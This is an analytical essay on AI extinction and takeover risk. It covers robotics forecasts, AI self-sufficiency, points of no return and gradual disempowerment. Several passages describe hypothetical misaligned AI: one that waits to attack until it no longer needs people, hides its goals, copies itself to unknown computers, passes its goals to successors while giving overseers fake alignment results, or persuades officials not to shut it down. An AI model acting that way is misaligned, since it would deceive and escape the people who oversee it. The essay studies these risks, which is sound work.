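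*We will be around in 30 years*, a LessWrong post, objects that "it would find a way" can support almost any conclusion. The post predicts that AGI will be extremely powerful and may kill large numbers of people, but it calls the appeal to unknown plans technically true and too easy to make. Nobody can refute that appeal, because if someone finds a flaw in one plan, its defenders can reply that the AI would choose a better one.

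A commenter objected that the post treated a task as impossible until someone described how to do it, which is a poor way to judge what a capable planner can achieve. The commenter asked whether the author had spent five minutes trying to plan from the AI's point of view. The author had, and thought the plans would probably end with someone disconnecting the AI. Another commenter thought that powerful nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) was probably possible but wouldn't work at the first attempt, because it would need repeated physical tests, many of which would fail.

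Neither side is entirely right. An appeal to unknown means is reasonable when independent evidence shows that the goal is achievable and that greater ability helps to achieve it. Winning at chess meets both conditions, but faster-than-light travel fails the first. Killing everyone seems to meet the first, since RAND itself found a method that would physically work. So Yudkowsky and Soares need unknown means only to show that a superintelligence could cause extinction easily or soon, not to show that extinction is possible.

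It is much less certain that intelligence would help enough to make killing everyone easy. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book, calls the step from intelligence to power the weakest part of the argument. Chess players see the whole board, know all the rules and start with equal forces, but a new AI would have incomplete information and far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Even the best chess program would lose to a competent amateur if it started with only a king and two pawns.

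Kraus also finds a tension in the book's treatment of biology. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Elsewhere they argue that evolution is too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict particular results such as the peacock's tail. If living things are that unpredictable, an AI would have to test its designs, and living things take time to grow. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to shorten this process by getting more out of existing data, running simulations, allowing wide margins for error and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could save a great deal of time, but doubts that it would make inventions such as self-reproducing factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately cleverer than people.

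The cavalry comparison has the same weakness. The modern army would win because of two centuries of industry as well as better ideas. Modern engineers who arrived in 1825 with their knowledge but no equipment would eventually have beaten the cavalry, but they would first have needed steel, fuel, machine tools and workers. Getting these could have taken years, and the cavalry might have caught them in the meantime.

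The possibility of an unknown method is therefore a good reason not to be sure that the last gap will be long. But we don't know how long such a method would take to develop, so the possibility doesn't show that the gap will be short.

### Who would have to want it

RAND's first requirement is that the AI has the goal of causing extinction. According to the report, extinction isn't plausible in its three scenarios unless someone is trying to bring it about. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sorts the ways AI could be involved by who intends to kill: states, other institutions, individuals, AI itself, or no one. It illustrates each case with a story.

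| Who intends to kill | What happens | Does anyone aim to kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over the workforce and then politics. Farmland gives way to solar panels and other infrastructure, and most people starve. | No |
| States | Countries let drones defend their borders under fixed rules. Each attack triggers a larger one, until a world war kills almost everyone. | No |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases pathogens, after making a vaccine for its staff. | No |
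| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity dead practise an attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out. | Yes |
| AI | Two AIs take control with the help of human allies and keep the survivors content. Once their economy no longer needs people, they use them as raw material. | Yes, eventually |

The five categories cover every case, because either someone intends a killing or no one does. This makes the taxonomy a useful checklist, but the stories aren't evidence of how likely any case is. Critch and Tsimerman offer the stories as possibilities that people can avoid.

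In their first three stories, nobody sets out to kill everyone. They count a war or a company's attack as intentional because someone means to kill some people, even if the deaths then go far beyond what anyone wanted. The two works use different standards, which explains the apparent contradiction with RAND. Killing almost everyone is a good deal easier than killing everyone, and in the company's story the vaccinated staff might well survive. The story without any intention to kill is also quite unlike RAND's scenarios. Over several years, machines that already hold economic and political power take the land that feeds people. People die from that loss, so no single attack has to reach every hiding place.

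Intent also affects when the danger begins. Individuals who wanted to kill everyone would supply the goal and could do some of the physical work themselves, so they might need AI to do much less than it would have to do alone. That danger could come before superintelligence, although they would still face the problem RAND raised of killing the last survivors. The scenario in which robots take over the economy requires no hostile plan, but it depends on having enough robots to replace human workers almost everywhere, which could take many years after the first superintelligence.

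### How the difficulty sets the last gap

If a superintelligence could easily kill everyone or take permanent control, the first one would be existentially dangerous as soon as it existed. There would be no gap between the last two milestones, so all preparation would have to happen before then. If it is hard, a superintelligence would become existentially dangerous only after it got what it lacked, which might be technology that doesn't exist yet, enough robots, or access to systems that people haven't connected it to.

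Suppose one route to catastrophe requires a new weapon, which takes three years to develop, and a large population of robots, which takes eight years to build. The route takes eight years if both can happen at the same time, or eleven if the robots have to come first because they do the laboratory work. Suppose a second route requires only that AI gets control of enough of government and the economy, which takes six years. The last gap is then six years, however difficult the weapon is to develop.

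A long gap therefore requires every route to be slow. RAND examined three and found serious obstacles on all of them, which is good evidence about those three, at least while people are still in charge. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply concerns a route that avoids most of those obstacles, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect routes that nobody has listed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that one of these other routes would work almost immediately, and otherwise expects the gap to last at least ten years. Their median estimate should be ten years or more, but they should still prepare for a 30% chance of almost no gap.

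## Whether AI could survive without people

RAND's list of what an AI would need to cause extinction includes the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra treats this ability as a separate milestone. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, along with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

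She wanted a milestone that people couldn't water down. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, she described a panel on which seven of the ten members expected AGI by 2030, which the moderator had defined as AI that can do everything humans can do. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she questioned some of them, they backed away from the definition and said that we more or less have AGI already. It would be hard to claim that we already have AI that could carry on after a plague had killed everyone.

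### What the machines would have to do

AI runs on hardware that wears out. To survive without people, an AI population would need robots to run, repair and eventually replace its power stations and data centres. The robots would wear out too, so other robots would have to repair them or build new ones.

To grow, the AI would have to make more copies of itself. At first it might fit more copies onto the chips it had, by improving its code or training smaller models to imitate larger ones. Once those gains ran out, it would need more chips. In Cotra's example, robots mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, and build data centres and new power sources for the finished chips. Over longer periods, the AI would need new science to replace materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and protect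 itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

No AI can survive without people today. An AI could be able to do all the work needed to keep itself running and still not be self-sufficient, because nobody had given it that work. If people were still running the power stations when they died, the AI would have to build enough robots to take over before the grid failed.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work as soon as AI is good enough. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. The industry is lightly regulated and adopts new technology readily, and an AI company with a slow supplier could start doing the supplier's work itself.

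### Killing everyone too early

Cotra argues that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would be "taking themselves down with us". The power would fail, repairs would stop, and the AIs could never do what they wanted with the world. An AI that wants to survive and understands this dependence should therefore wait. The AI in the AI 2027 scenario delays its attack for this reason.

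If Cotra is right, an AI that cares about its own future and reasons well about it would not deliberately exterminate humanity before AI is self-sufficient.

Most goals give an AI a reason to consider whether it could survive without people, since it can't pursue a goal once it stops running. But an AI might have a goal it can finish in an afternoon, or its only goal might be for people to die. An AI also has little future to protect if it expects its developer to replace it next month with a model that has different goals, which is why the weak AGIs in yrimon's post might try something desperate.

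Human attackers have no such reason to wait. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, small groups want humanity dead, and they would hardly care if the AI that helped them stopped working a week later. And in an accident, such as a war that escalates further than anyone intended, nobody decides to kill everyone, so the question of whether the AI would survive doesn't come up.

An AI could also misjudge whether it still needs people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether those people are essential. The only complete test would be to remove them. An overconfident AI might kill a few thousand technicians it needed to keep running, while a cautious one would wait longer than it had to.

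Still, an AI that isn't self-sufficient would struggle to cause human extinction even if it didn't mind dying. The last survivors are the hardest people to kill, and by the time only they were left, most power station workers would be dead. The AI would probably shut down before it could search every island and shelter. It would need a method that kept working without it, such as a disease that continued to spread or a greenhouse gas that stayed in the air for centuries. Human attackers who relied on AI to hunt down survivors would have the same problem.

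The argument also applies only to an AI killing everyone, not to an AI taking control. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take control while it still needs people.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds in the automation of any field. For each one, she asks what would happen to the field's output if all the people, or all the machines, disappeared.

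A field reaches adequacy when machines could make at least some progress in it without people. Farming hasn't reached it. Without tractors and other machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall to zero. A field reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people would. At supremacy, losing the people would speed the field up, because they hinder it more than they help. Chess has already reached supremacy. Someone playing with a program's help can at best draw against another program, and only by accepting every move their own program suggests.

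The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. If AI research would slow down by 90% without people and by 60% without AI, it has reached adequacy but not parity. If the figures later became 30% and 95%, it would have passed parity but not reached supremacy. Cotra has elsewhere defined full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. That point is somewhere between parity and supremacy.

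She applies the thresholds to two fields, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. She thinks these two fields will set the pace for all the others.

| Threshold | Test | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, work continues at some pace | By about 2028, and possibly already | After supremacy in AI research |
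| Parity | Losing the AIs would do more damage than losing the people | About two years later | After adequacy in production |
| Supremacy | Losing the people would speed up the work | Within another year | After parity in production |

Cotra's best guess is that today's AI agents would get stuck if they had to do AI research alone, and progress would stop within weeks. She isn't certain, and she thinks it will be hard to notice when AIs become able to do it, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could only just manage it.

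She expects the later milestones to follow quickly because each one speeds up progress towards the next. At parity in AI research, millions of researchers would in effect be improving AI instead of thousands. She thinks the resulting AIs could learn new skills from far less data than current models need, including skills in mining, electrical engineering and chip manufacturing. After that, automating production would mainly require building enough robots and using AI in enough places.

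She gave 80,000 Hours a rough timetable. AI that beats every human expert at remote computer work would probably arrive in the early 2030s. The AI might then take another year or two to gain control of enough machinery to make and repair everything it runs on.

Adequacy in AI production roughly means that AI is barely self-sufficient. Supremacy in production comes well after that. By then, Cotra writes, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI could easily take over the world if it wanted to.

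The step from research to production is the least certain part of this forecast, because AI can improve its software inside existing data centres, but the robots have to be built in factories.

### The debate with Timothy B. Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and has said it might happen within five. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

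Cotra and Lee disagree more about when AI will have the necessary machinery than about when it will be intelligent enough. According to Cotra, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. So for most of the forty years or more between their median forecasts, Lee expects AI to be intelligent enough but to lack the physical bodies it needs. If Lee is right, the last gap could be decades long on any route to catastrophe that requires AI to survive without people.

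Lee's general reason is that physical technology takes longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then. Its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he doesn't think the hardware needed any breakthrough.

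Cotra described similar arguments about economic growth to 80,000 Hours. People who expect slow change point out that the most advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, and that neither electricity nor computers visibly raised the rate. People who expect fast change look further back, to around 3000 BC, when growth was perhaps 0.1% a year. They think growth sped up because more people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. If AIs and robots could do everything needed to make more AIs and robots, a similar loop could run much faster.

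### Hands and brains

Lee doubts that current humanoid robots have good enough bodies. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force. Cotra suspects that the AI controlling the robots is the bigger problem, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, existing robots could become useful as soon as better AI controlled them.

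Robots improved quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, Google DeepMind released its first model able to control a whole humanoid. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) described the model as still short of human-level dexterity. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that, with five-fingered hands, the model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36% of attempts to screw one in, and 32% of attempts at a task with a dustpan. With simple two-fingered grippers, it succeeded 74% to 90% of the time, though on different tasks.

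*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version in November. Apollo 2 humanoids running the new model worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They moved metal brackets from bins of loose parts into trays, in the order each car needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). In the laboratory, the model's success rate was 30% to 100% higher than earlier versions', depending on the task. The July model had also controlled an Apollo 2, so much of the improvement probably came from better software.

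A 96% success rate is impressive for a humanoid robot but low for a machine that has to manage without people. If each step succeeded 96% of the time, the robot would finish a 25-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time. The robots at Mercedes could correct some problems by themselves, but without people, they or other machines would have to correct all of them.

UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult. Lee makes a similar point about Waymo's self-driving cars, which handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. Predicting how long they would take to reach 99.99% proved very hard.

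General-purpose language models can now control robots too, but they are clumsy. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November test in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. The models wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. They had five practice runs at each of ten tasks before the firm changed the room layouts and lighting.

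GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models steered the robot perfectly around a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total. Whenever the robot lifted a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms.

The separate controller helped a lot. Anthropic found in July that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can tell a robot arm exactly where to move its gripper, and people have used it to slice cucumbers. But it is far too slow for most tasks because it has to stop and think for seconds at a time, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

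Even a high score can be hard to interpret. The same model briefly led the simulated benchmark RoboDojo, but Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* attributes its lead to tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. The model struggled with precise movements, so a slightly different choice of tasks could have kept it out of first place.

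Some evidence supports Cotra's view that robots' brains matter more than their hands. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of challenges for humanoids said he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations. In an experiment Laurente-Ticong describes, better control software, with no change to the language model, let Astra stand three bottles upright in all ten attempts instead of five and cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to 4.

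In the debate, Cotra said she would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, but so far it hasn't. Lee could accept that hands matter less than he thought and still expect a long wait, because he is at least as worried about how long robots last.

### Durability and numbers

A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries. Lee contrasts it with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor wouldn't be worth buying.

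Durability also determines how many robots a given number of factories can keep at work. Factories that make 10 million robots a year will eventually keep 100 million in use if each lasts ten years, 10 million if each lasts one year, and fewer than 200,000 if each fails after a week and nobody can repair it. A high success rate at sorting brackets doesn't show how long a robot will last.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to the 100 million or one billion cheap, easily repaired robots that could replace people. In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

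They then suppose that robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. New factories take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if every reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. More complicated hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, so manufacturers might have to choose between better hands and more robots.

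Denain and Rivière conclude that output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. If factories made 2 million in 2031 and doubled their output every year, they would have made over 100 million by the end of 2036. If they made 10 million in 2031, they would pass that total by the end of 2034.

These figures make Cotra's ten years look possible, but only if useful robots arrive very soon and last long enough to accumulate. The estimates are for an expansion run by people. Robots that helped build more robots could speed it up, as could a superintelligence managing the work, but either would have to come early to make much difference by 2036.

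### What only the chip workers know

Lee also doubts that AI would know everything it needed to. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

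Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because automating it is profitable, so AI will already have much of the knowledge. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from its mistakes.

Lee wasn't sure that the profits would be large, since a chip factory might not run much faster without its workers. Cotra answered that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so there will be strong pressure to build more factories. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, thought a shortage of trained people could hold back that expansion. She added that chip factories depend on thousands of suppliers, many of which may have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the suppliers' work too, much as general-purpose language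 models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

Lee's thought experiment fits an accident better than a planned attack. In an accident, the workers would die without warning, and any knowledge they hadn't passed on would be lost. An AI planning to kill everyone could first watch the workers for years, or ask them questions. Having to learn this undocumented knowledge would delay the attack, but probably not by decades if people were already using AI throughout the industry.

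### A route without robots

Nearly all of Lee's objections concern machines made of metal and plastic, which Cotra thinks AI might skip. A superintelligence in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. These might use less energy than robots, and they wouldn't need a supply of precision gearboxes.

Lee accepts that enough intelligent AIs would probably become self-sufficient eventually, which is one reason he doesn't call it impossible, but he thinks it could take decades. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Nobody knows how to manufacture something that heals like a cut finger, either.

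This disagreement is harder to settle than the one about robots, because there is no production trend to extend. The answer depends on how quickly AI far smarter than any human could discover radically new technology, and on how much of that work would have to wait for experiments. Cotra doesn't think anyone can confidently give the biological route a very low probability. Someone who agreed with Lee about robots could still forecast a much earlier date than he does.

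### AI that still needs some people

Besides full self-sufficiency, Cotra suggests forecasting weaker milestones, defined by how many people a population of AIs would need to keep going and whether those people would have to be experts. In one version, people without special training wear head-mounted cameras and get instructions from an AI through earpieces.

Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can affordably do everything people do. It avoids his main objections, since the people supply the hands and durable bodies and the AI supplies the knowledge. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

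Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI would need to survive. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with perhaps a few thousand people doing the rest. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, probably in the tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't do are spread around the world. If a factory needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that the robots can't.

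Lee expects the economy to move in this direction anyway, with specialised robots doing 95% to 99% of a job and a person carrying parts to them and repairing them. He would take a rapid increase in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong. Cotra would watch for any kind of automation in chip factories and power stations. She wants researchers to work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and to track that number over time. She guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people.

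An AI that needed 10 million workers to survive would have a reason to keep them alive, along with whoever grew their food. But 10 million is only about one person in 830, so self-preservation would give the AI much less reason to spare the other 8 billion or so.

Cotra thinks the weaker milestones will probably matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency. If an AI needed tens of millions of workers, they could stop it by refusing to cooperate, and it would be hard to force or persuade them all. An AI that needed only a thousand could look for volunteers among billions of people.

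## Losing the ability to stop it before anyone dies

Workers who keep an AI running can act as a safeguard only while they want to stop it and are free to try. To prevent a catastrophe, people have to act before the point of no return, which could come years before the first death and perhaps before AGI. The sequencing argument instead dates the danger from when AI could kill everyone. This is a more serious objection to the argument than any claim about unknown weapons, because even someone who accepts that humanity is very hard to kill can raise it.

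### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that people who use AI forecasts to plan their careers should plan around the day when people working on AI risk lose most of their power to reduce it. That day could come years before AI has firm political control of the world, which is what most people mean by "takeover". Suppose someone expects AI to take over in 15 years and therefore spends the next six on a doctorate. If people working on AI risk will lose most of their power to reduce it in five years, the doctorate comes too late, even if the AI then needs another ten years to take control.

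He gave three examples:

- A developer has a superhuman AGI that is still confined to its computers, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Once they release theirs, the only thing that could oppose it is another unaligned AGI.
- Many narrow AIs are spreading through the economy, and their abilities are improving much faster than the methods for making them safe. So much money depends on AI that a slowdown is politically impossible.
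- AI is very good at persuasion and not much else. Political factions have used it so heavily that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously.

Only the first example needs AGI. Kokotajlo also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes a similar point about existential risks in general. The effects of climate change, for instance, come long after their causes, so what matters is when people can still do something about them.

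In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that the point of no return would probably come before AI noticeably sped up world economic growth. The skills needed to win in politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to transform every industry. An AI could also use them sooner, since a propaganda campaign might take months while a company might need years to build new products. People who wait for economic statistics to show that AI has become powerful could therefore act too late.

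A single day is a simplification. Kokotajlo acknowledges that people could lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have started. The date also depends on who is trying to intervene and what powers they have. A government may still be able to act after a research group no longer can, because it can close data centres. New tools can also move the date. If inspectors found a reliable way to check that no country was secretly training AI, a treaty that had looked hopeless might become possible again.

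### How Alexander's definition differs

Scott Alexander's definition, in *My AI Opinions*, covers both an AI's power to kill and its hold on government and the economy, but it depends on what humanity as a whole could do, not just the people working on AI risk. In Kokotajlo's laboratory example, the point Alexander defines might not have passed yet, because governments could still close every AI company if they chose to. Kokotajlo considers it too late because there is no time to persuade them, so his definition can give an earlier date for the same events.

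Alexander also asks only what would happen if an AI wanted to eliminate humanity, so his point of no return is the date when people's survival starts to depend on what AI wants. If the AI wished them well, people could pass that point and never notice. Given the effort companies now put into safety, he thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point would want humanity gone. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's future, such as an AI that obeys a brutal regime.

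### Gradual disempowerment

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could permanently lose control without an attack or a superintelligent agent. They argue that companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, so both have to give people some of what they want. That need disappears if AI becomes a better and cheaper alternative in almost every role, from labour and decision-making to art and companionship. No AI has to seek power for this to happen. Companies that replace their staff and ministries that let AI draft their laws may only be trying to keep up with their rivals.

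Losses in one area worsen losses in others. People without wages pay little tax, so their government has less reason to listen to them, and its laws may increasingly favour whoever owns the AI. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with countries that live on oil revenue, and argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper is wrong to say that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". Both governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in politics, which may be closer to how disempowerment would begin.

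Handing work to AI isn't enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way to regain control.

The main criticism comes from Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power rather than with everyone powerless. People would lose their wages, but some would still own companies and other assets, and AI could invest for them. If AIs earned money too, governments could tax that income at more than 50%.

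Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control, because they are few enough to make a deal and their AI advisers, if aligned, could truthfully warn them of the danger. He guesses that a future in which aligned AI still leaves everybody powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also expects people to understand a gradual problem better as it develops, which would help them respond.

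He found the story more convincing when he tried to improve it. In his version, about 20 companies in several rival blocs develop the most advanced AI, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt it for customers. The AI flatters people and plays down long-term dangers, though not as part of a plot, and most customers prefer it to honest AI. Those who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

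If Davidson is right about concentrated power, that changes who ends up in charge, but it is little reassurance to everyone else. A few hundred people holding power that nobody could ever challenge could be an existential catastrophe, even if no AI had taken over. His argument about alignment also depends on whose wishes the AI follows. An AI that does exactly what a company or ministry wants is aligned in the ordinary sense, but it could still help that institution stop depending on people.

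Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these accounts every change reinforces the next and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects serious conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives, because people react to what they think is coming. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. But strikes work because employers need their workers, and a strike by people AI has already replaced would do the employer no harm, so resistance would have to come early, while people still had something to withhold.

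### Takeover without extinction

An AI that took control could kill people later or not at all, as RAND's critics pointed out. Nate Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* gives reasons why an AI completely indifferent to people might still kill them. It could use the energy in living things, and if it enclosed the Sun to collect power, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, so getting rid of them would be safer for the AI than watching them. A long exchange under the post deals with how likely an AI that took control would be to kill people.

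The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions, but that this was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly. An AI that cared slightly about people might likewise give up that small share to let them live.

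Christiano's estimate was still as high as 50% because an AI might have other reasons to kill. He thought the most likely reason was a war between AIs, in which one might seize people's resources or ruin their environment to get a few days ahead of a rival. A fairly weak AI might kill many people to carry out a threat, or because it had no other way to control them. An AI might also have a goal that conflicted with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

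Soares doubted that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because he thought a single AI could more easily gain a decisive lead. He accepted that an AI might care a little about something resembling people, but he thought it might then build an improved imitation of humanity, which he wouldn't count as survival. He said the post covered only complete indifference, and he hadn't thought much about the alternatives because he cared mainly about humanity's long-term future. Another commenter replied that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed.

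In the comments on Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, one commenter argued that an AI could care a little about humans and still not spare them. The commenter compared it to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, if sparing the Earth eventually required giving up a galaxy, and the AI wanted the galaxy more, it would take the galaxy. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources. He thought even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy.

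Nobody has direct evidence of what a superintelligence would want, and estimates of how many people a takeover would kill change easily. One participant in the discussion with Soares first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then later lowered it to about 20%. Neither Soares nor Christiano suggests that the survivors would get control back. If Christiano is right that weaker AIs have more reason to kill, an early takeover could be deadlier than a late one.

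### A misaligned AI in a laboratory

Suppose a developer's newest AI has goals of its own and is clever enough to hide them. While it runs only on the developer's computers, someone can switch it off, so Alexander's point hasn't passed. That point could pass if the AI copies itself to computers that nobody knows about and gains the means to survive and win from there. The AI might not need to escape. If it helped to train its successors, it could give them its own goals, and the developer would then sell those successors to the rest of the world. The point would pass at some stage of that expansion, probably without any unusual event to mark it.

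In Kokotajlo's version, the date when it becomes too late depends on the rivals. If they are one year from building a similar AI and persuading them to stop would take two years, it is already too late, even though the existing AI has done nothing.

The developer in that version would know that it had no way to align the AI, so it could tell that it was in trouble. If the AI was hiding its goals, the developer might have no idea. Alexander thinks people would have a reasonable chance of catching it. To pass on its goals, the AI would have to do real alignment research for itself while giving people fake results. Researchers could look for signs of lying in its internal workings, or offer other AIs a reward for exposing it. But if they found nothing, they couldn't be sure whether the AI was honest or just good at passing their tests.

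### An economy that cannot run without AI

Suppose AI runs most of the power grid, the payment system and food distribution, and the people who used to do those jobs have retired or forgotten how. People will have lost the ability to stop the AI once they could no longer bring themselves to switch it off, even if they learned it was dangerous. If doing without AI would mean a month of late deliveries in 2032 but mass starvation in 2040, they would lose that ability at some point between those years, without any event to mark when.

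Getting the skills back could be slow. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of dependence on AI, a society that delegates a skill for ten years needs centuries of practice to recover it. Perfectly reliable AI leaves people in the model most vulnerable in the long run, because they never have a reason to practise. Recovery takes centuries because the model assumes that skills return very slowly once almost nobody has them. Real countries have trained whole professions within a generation, using books and foreign teachers. But even ten years would be far too long if people needed the lost skills to produce food.

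However, people might be able to keep both AI and a running economy by replacing the systems they distrust one at a time. They would then lose the ability to stop the AI only if there were no AI they could trust, or if the existing systems could block the replacement. The AI may also still depend on workers who can refuse to help.

This kind of dependence is easier to detect than a hidden AI. A government could switch off the AI in one region for a day and see what stopped working. Economic statistics would be less useful. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity booms while human control declines. People could keep their formal authority long after they had lost the ability to use it, with ministers still signing laws and directors still holding board meetings.

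Kokotajlo's example requires less dependence on AI. The economy could still manage without it, but too many people profit from it to allow a slowdown. That stage would probably come earlier, and it might not be final, since an election or a frightening accident could change the politics.

### A highly persuasive AI

A sufficiently persuasive AI could leave people able to stop it but no longer willing to. Persuading a few hundred officials, executives and engineers might be enough, if they were the ones who could shut it down.

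Persuasion alone may not make the loss permanent, because opinions can change back. The AI would have to use it to get something harder to reverse, such as control of the armed forces. Persuasion is probably best understood as a quick way into the other two situations, since an AI could persuade people to let it out of a laboratory or put it in charge of an economy. Kokotajlo's example doesn't need an AI with goals, because human factions use the persuasion tools on each other. Their quarrels could waste the years in which people might have acted, though quarrels sometimes end.

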